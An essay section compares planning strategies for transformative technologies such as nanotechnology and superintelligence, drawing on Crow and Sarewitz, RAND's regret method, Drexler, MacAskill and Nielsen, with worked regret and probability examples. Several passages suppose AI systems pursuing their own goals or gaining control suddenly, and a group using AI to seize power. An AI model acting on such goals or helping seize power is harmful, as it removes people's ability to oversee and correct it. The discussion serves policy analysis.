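In *Nanotechnology and Societal Transformation*, a paper for a US government workshop in 2000, Crow and Sarewitz argued that the government should prepare for nanotechnology's effects on society, even though they called those effects impossible to predict. They thought officials treated new technology like a game of billiards, in which an invention hits one part of society, that part hits another, and somebody responds after each collision. The mechanical cotton picker, for example, put millions of black sharecroppers in the American South out of work and set off a thirty-year migration of five million people to northern cities.

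To help officials respond sooner, they proposed studying how societies had coped with past technologies and keeping a running record of nanotechnology research and its products. They also wanted to track public attitudes and have scientists, officials and members of the public assess new work while they could still influence it.

They made some predictions themselves, including one about medical sensors. Suppose that ten people in every thousand will die young, nobody knows which ten, and each life insurance policy pays $100,000. An insurer breaks even by charging everyone $1,000. If a cheap sensor identifies the ten, the insurer will want to charge each of them $100,000, and insurance will no longer help the people who need it. This forecast is conditional, so people can use it without knowing when the sensors will arrive.

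Bostrom was right to reply that adapting already relies on prediction, but he disagreed with Crow and Sarewitz less than it seems. They denied only that preparation needs accurate prediction, and he agreed that flexible plans are often a good idea. He added that there may be traps people can avoid only by foreseeing them.

The history of nuclear weapons shows the difference between mistakes people can learn from and mistakes nobody would survive. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) recounts that the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb expected an explosion of 6 megatons in 1954 and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not react. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation, but physicists could learn from the mistake. In 1946, physicists had also calculated whether a thermonuclear explosion would ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere,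 which would have left nobody to adapt, and concluded that it would not.

Adapting also takes time. Rejeski (2011) writes that a government overtaken by technology can either speed up and risk making bad policy or become irrelevant. Nielsen points out that societies often defend themselves only as fast as their institutions can act, however quickly somebody discovers the threat. As of 2014 the United States spent over $300 billion a year on fire safety, including building materials, inspections and alarms, and no country could create such a system in a few months. If AI produces a century of progress in a decade, a government that needs five years to pass and enforce a law will see fifty years' worth of new technology arrive while it deals with the first problem.

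Adaptive planning suits a world in which people stay in charge, can keep up with change, and can reverse their mistakes. If nanotechnology let someone build a devastating weapon at home, people might still be in charge but unable to keep up with change or reverse their mistakes.

### Plans that do tolerably well in many futures

Planners can check in advance how well an adaptive plan would cope. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) presents a method for doing this, developed at RAND, an American policy research organisation. The method is designed for what the book calls deep uncertainty, when people don't know, or can't agree on, how the world works, how likely the outcomes are, or how good each would be.

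A computer generates hundreds to millions of scenarios, and the planners look for a strategy that does reasonably well in nearly all of them. The computer then searches for futures in which that strategy fails, the planners revise it, and the search starts again. They compare strategies by regret, which in any given future is

regret = (best score any strategy achieves) − (score of the chosen strategy)

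Suppose a government is deciding how to regulate powerful AI. It can wait for problems to appear, impose strict rules now, or adopt a staged plan, with mild rules now and strict ones once an agreed warning sign appears. The table gives each plan an invented score out of 100, with its regret in brackets.

| Plan | People stay in charge | AI gains power slowly | AI gains power suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
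| Wait | 90 (0) | 40 (35) | 10 (60) |
| Strict rules now | 60 (30) | 70 (5) | 70 (0) |
| Staged plan | 85 (5) | 75 (0) | 20 (50) |

If the government considers only the first two futures, the staged plan is clearly best, because its regret is never more than 5. In the third future, the government has no time to act on the warning sign, and the staged plan's regret is 50. If the government includes that future, adopting strict rules now has the smallest worst-case regret.

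But judging plans by their worst regret gives a far-fetched future as much influence as a likely one. Lempert and colleagues therefore leave probabilities until the end, then ask how likely the bad futures would have to be to change the decision. In the example, if the first two futures are equally likely, strict rules have a lower average regret than the staged plan only when the chance of a sudden transition is above about 23%. The government can therefore choose between these two plans by judging whether the chance is above or below that threshold, without an exact forecast.

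Their own test case was how to combine economic growth with a clean environment over the twenty-first century. No fixed policy did well across the whole range of futures. Firm pollution targets did better but failed where they were very expensive to meet. The most promising strategy, called Safety Valve, set targets for the following ten years and relaxed them if meeting them cost more than 1% of national income. In a sample of 2,278 futures, it did much worse than the best alternative in only 51. Planners should prefer the main rival strategy only if each of those 51 were nearly ten times as likely as any other future, which would raise their combined probability from about 2% to almost 19%.

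Lempert and colleagues warn that the method can fail if the scenarios are not varied enough, and that in some futures no available strategy does well. The first problem is worse for superintelligence than for pollution, because economists have rough models of how growth and pollution affect each other, but nobody has a tested model of a society run by superintelligent agents. If Vinge's strong claim were true, the scenarios would leave out most of what mattered. His weaker claim is less of a problem, because a planner can include "one agent gains control within a year" as a scenario without knowing how the agent would do it.

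### Working backwards from a good outcome

Comparing regrets won't help much if every plan on the list is bad. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler looks for new options by imagining a future that most people would welcome, asking what it would require, and working back to what people could do now. Crow and Sarewitz similarly wanted science policy to start from desired social outcomes instead of research budgets. Drexler doesn't estimate how likely the good future is, writing that "predictions and odds are for spectators" while participants weigh options.

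Peace between great powers that all have advanced AI would require each power to trust its own defences and be able to check that nobody was preparing an attack. Inspectors would need a way to detect weapons without learning other secrets, perhaps through software that removes sensitive details or a system that opens records only when several parties agree. Analysts can work on such tools while their governments are still competing, so that leaders have a plan ready if they later change their minds.

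The leaders would also have to prefer sharing to racing. Drexler thinks they might, because AI could make total resources so much larger. His argument assumes that each doubling of a country's resources is worth about the same to it, so value grows with the logarithm of resources. Suppose two equal rivals can either share a thousandfold increase in resources or race for it, with the winner taking 90% of the total and the loser staying where it is today. Sharing gives each country 1,000 times what it has now, worth ln(1,000) ≈ 6.9. Winning gives 1,800 times, worth ln(1,800) ≈ 7.5, and losing is worth ln(1) = 0. Racing is worthwhile only if the chance of losing is below about 8%.

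If leaders instead value resources in proportion to the amount, racing is worthwhile as long as the chance of losing is below about 44%. The plan therefore depends on forecasting what leaders want. Hanson doubted that nations would lose interest in having more than their rivals.

Working backwards from a goal needs fewer forecasts than predicting the whole route, since the planner only has to understand one series of steps, but every step has to work. Drexler's plan depends on people being able to direct AI as a resource. If AI systems come to pursue their own goals, inspection treaties between governments will not control them, and years of work on the treaties may have taken attention away from the AIs.

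The method also can't show that a good outcome is achievable, since planners may know exactly what outcome they want and still find no way to reach it. It is probably most useful for adding plans to a table of regrets, where planners can see how those plans do in futures that don't go as hoped.

### Acting before options close

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* sets out an objection to early planning. If AI will soon give much better advice than people can, it might make sense to leave the hardest problems until then. On this view, other preparations will be useless if superintelligence turns against people, and if it does what people want, it can solve the remaining problems for them.

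MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some problems can wait. Paying more scientists to look for drugs by hand has limited value if AI will soon search far faster. They think work on nanotechnology can mostly wait too, because they expect the technology to come late in the period of rapid progress, but they would like a few people to study it now in case it affects other problems.

They think other problems can't wait. A group could seize a country with AI that is useful but not yet superintelligent, and would then control the more capable systems that came later, so nobody else could ask those systems to restore the balance of power. Other kinds of preparation are slow even with excellent advice. Countries can take years to negotiate a treaty, and a president elected shortly before a rapid transition might hold office throughout it.

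Early rules may also last. Governments are now settling norms for autonomous weapons, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027. The previous important one had stayed almost unchanged for nearly sixty years.

Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of all of them, so both could gain by promising now to share. Once one of them has superintelligence, it has no reason to make that promise. Better forecasting could therefore do harm. If an AI convinced both governments that one had a 95% chance of winning, that government would have much less reason to sign.

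MacAskill's essay *How to Make the Future Better*, published by Forethought, lists more specific proposals. Companies could train AI to refuse to help with coups, and armies could buy AI from several suppliers so that no single company could control them all. Democratic countries besides the United States could make more of the most advanced chips, which would give them bargaining power during a rapid transition. Donors could pay for AI to research these questions as soon as it is good enough. MacAskill warns that many of his ideas may be mistaken or even harmful.

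The case for acting early is strongest if lock-in is near and people can tell which actions would improve it. Without lock-in, most effects of early action would fade well before the year 3000. Buying military AI from several suppliers might still be worthwhile for its benefits over the next few decades, but detailed rules about who owns distant stars would probably be wasted effort. If people can't tell which actions are improvements, early action may lock in a mistake that later generations would have avoided.

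### Keeping options open

A planner who doubts her own judgement could try to stop anyone from settling the most important questions yet. The Forethought essay suggests, for instance, that countries agree not to claim resources beyond the solar system without international approval. It also recommends laws that expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should lapse after 19 years, so that past generations would not govern living ones.

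MacAskill's more recent example is Intelsat, an international project to build the first global network of communications satellites. Countries joined under temporary agreements, began negotiating permanent ones five years later, and brought those into force four years after that. Because the first agreements were temporary, other countries were more willing to join the project with the United States.

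But good laws can expire too. Suppose a constitution bans using AI to seize permanent power, but the ban expires unless it is renewed every 20 years, and each renewal has a 95% chance of succeeding. The chance that all 48 renewals before the year 3000 succeed is 0.95^48, or about 9%. Laws that expire help most when people are unsure what the right rule is, as with legal rights for AI systems, but they are a poor choice for rules meant to keep later options open.

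Slowing AI development could delay many irreversible choices at once. Forethought's essay argues that American and Chinese leaders might both want a slowdown, since extremely fast growth could threaten their positions. Each side would worry that the other might secretly speed up, but MacAskill thinks they could cooperate because each would probably detect cheating and could respond. One country could also limit how many power stations it builds each year and see whether its rival does the same.

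An obvious objection is that delay also has lasting effects. While one country waits, a less careful one may catch up. A country or project with a large enough lead could slow down safely, but MacAskill acknowledges that this could leave one dangerously powerful organisation in control. Delay intended to keep every option open could then help produce a permanent tyranny.

Suppose that a government has a 50% chance of making a good permanent decision today, and a 60% chance if it spends twenty years learning first. In each of those years there is a risk r that somebody else makes the decision first, and makes it badly. Waiting gives a better chance of a good result only if

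0.6 × (1 − r)^20 > 0.5

which requires r to be below about 0.9% a year. At 2% a year, waiting reduces the chance of a good decision to 40%. Whether delay helps therefore depends on how much people would learn and on how well they could restrain everyone else in the meantime.

*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz 2017), an outline of Bostrom's 2014 book, gives another argument against slowing research. Society will prepare seriously for superintelligence only once a large research effort is under way. An effort that starts earlier will take longer to succeed, because it builds on less advanced technology, so people will have more time to prepare. The argument had some force in 2014, but it has much less in late 2026, when the research effort is already enormous and the remaining time may be short.

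Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, responds to Bostrom's suggestion that we might delay or rethink AI. He accepts that AI raises problems nobody can yet solve, but distinguishes those we can rationally expect to solve from those we can't. The distinction is useful, but applying it means forecasting the growth of knowledge, which raises the difficulties Popper described.

Delay makes most sense if people in the future will understand the choice better and will still be free to make it. If human institutions were going to stay in charge and correct their mistakes anyway, delay would help less and would still postpone new medicines and other benefits.

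### Choosing which technology comes first

Even if people can't stop a technology, they may still be able to influence when it arrives. In 2002, Bostrom proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect us from other technologies (quoted in Nielsen, *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, 2024). He called this differential technological development.

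He used it to argue that superintelligence should come before advanced nanotechnology, and repeated the argument in his 2014 book. A superintelligence could help design defences against nanotechnology quickly, which would shorten the dangerous period before those defences were ready. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. People will have to face the dangers of superintelligence in either order, but if it comes first and goes well, they will have its help with the dangers of nanotechnology.

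Suppose that creating superintelligence carries a 20% chance of catastrophe, and that a world with nanotechnology but no superintelligence has a 1% chance of catastrophe each year. Suppose also that a friendly superintelligence would reduce the total danger from nanotechnology to 1%. If superintelligence comes first, the chance of surviving both transitions is 0.8 × 0.99, or about 79%. If nanotechnology comes ten years before superintelligence, the chance is 0.99^10 × 0.8, or about 72%.

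The case for developing nanotechnology first is that people could use those ten years to prepare for superintelligence. They would still run the world, so they could learn from mistakes, and forecasters could predict their behaviour better than a superintelligence's. Nanotechnology would also make it easier to copy human brains, which Bostrom allowed might be a reason to want it first if copied brains were the safer route to superintelligence. In the example, this order is better if the preparation reduces the danger from superintelligence from 20% to below about 12%.

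More preparation time would not necessarily help. After thirty years, the chance of having avoided a catastrophe with nanotechnology would be only 74%, so even a perfectly safe superintelligence could not raise the overall chance to 79%. Nanotechnology would also make computers far cheaper, which could let many more groups build superintelligence and make it more dangerous. The two technologies may also arrive too close together for anyone to learn much in between.

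The reverse order would also be hard to bring about, because AI is already far ahead. If Hanson was right that full nanotechnology is one to three centuries away, people would have to hold AI back for most of that time. Because AI now speeds up work on nanotechnology, holding AI back could delay nanotechnology too. Bostrom's order therefore seems better on these assumptions, which include that the first superintelligence would help with nanotechnology rather than pursue some other goal.

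Nielsen doubts that anyone can reliably tell which technologies are protective in the long run. A country with a shield against nuclear missiles may be more willing to attack, because it has less to fear from retaliation. An army that has vaccinated its own soldiers against a disease could use that disease as a weapon. Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies that could reduce risk, while Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default.

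Superintelligence may be the best example. In 2002 Bostrom argued for promoting it because it would protect people from nanotechnology. By 2024 Nielsen suspected that few people would still call it protective, and he wondered whether people simply base their judgements on the danger they hear most about. If a classification can change that much in about twenty years, a planner should not rely on one to influence the year 3000. Nielsen recommends regular independent assessments, which make differential development a form of adaptive planning.

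He also thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. A ban can be worth having even if it won't stop the most determined actors. One company, ASML, has a near monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced computer chips, and the United States has pressed it to restrict sales to China. A rival might need more than a decade to match those machines. That delay would not satisfy a planner who wants a permanent ban, but it could be enough for one who only wants a defence to arrive before a weapon.

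In *Which Future?*, Nielsen argues that almost all possible technologies will never exist, however long people keep inventing. For example, proteins are built from 20 common amino acids, so a chain of 100 has 20^100, or about 10^130, possible sequences. That is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and nobody will ever make more than a tiny fraction of them. Institutions therefore help determine which technologies people get.

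Nielsen's argument doesn't refute Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture, because the conjecture is about capabilities rather than specific designs. Thousands of different proteins might do the same job, and a government that banned one deadly virus would not remove the ability to make others. The argument gives planners more hope of choosing between designs, such as safer and more dangerous reactors, than of keeping a whole capability out of the world for a thousand years.

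The table compares all these strategies under four views of the future. The views can overlap, since a superintelligence with known goals might also cause lock-in.

| Strategy | People stay in charge | A superintelligence's goals decide the outcome | Lock-in comes soon | Little is foreseeable after superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt as events unfold | Good while mistakes are reversible | Works only before it takes control | Probably too slow | Good until superintelligence arrives |
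| Seek low regret across many scenarios | Good, because rough models exist | Useful if the scenarios cover its likely goals | Useful if some scenarios are sudden | Weak, because the scenarios omit too much |
| Work backwards from a good outcome | Useful for finding new plans | Useful if people can choose its goals | Useful if the plans are ready in time | Weak, because links in the chain are missing |
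| Act before options close | Most effects fade within centuries | Strong if it changes who sets the goals | Strong, but mistakes last as well | Close to a gamble |
| Delay irreversible choices | Costs more and gains less | Strong if designers use the time well | Strong if rivals wait too | Reasonable, if the delay can hold |
| Change the order of arrival | Affects the next decades more than the year 3000 | Superintelligence first helps only if its goals are good | Changes who holds power when it happens | Nanotechnology first may buy a little time, at a risk |
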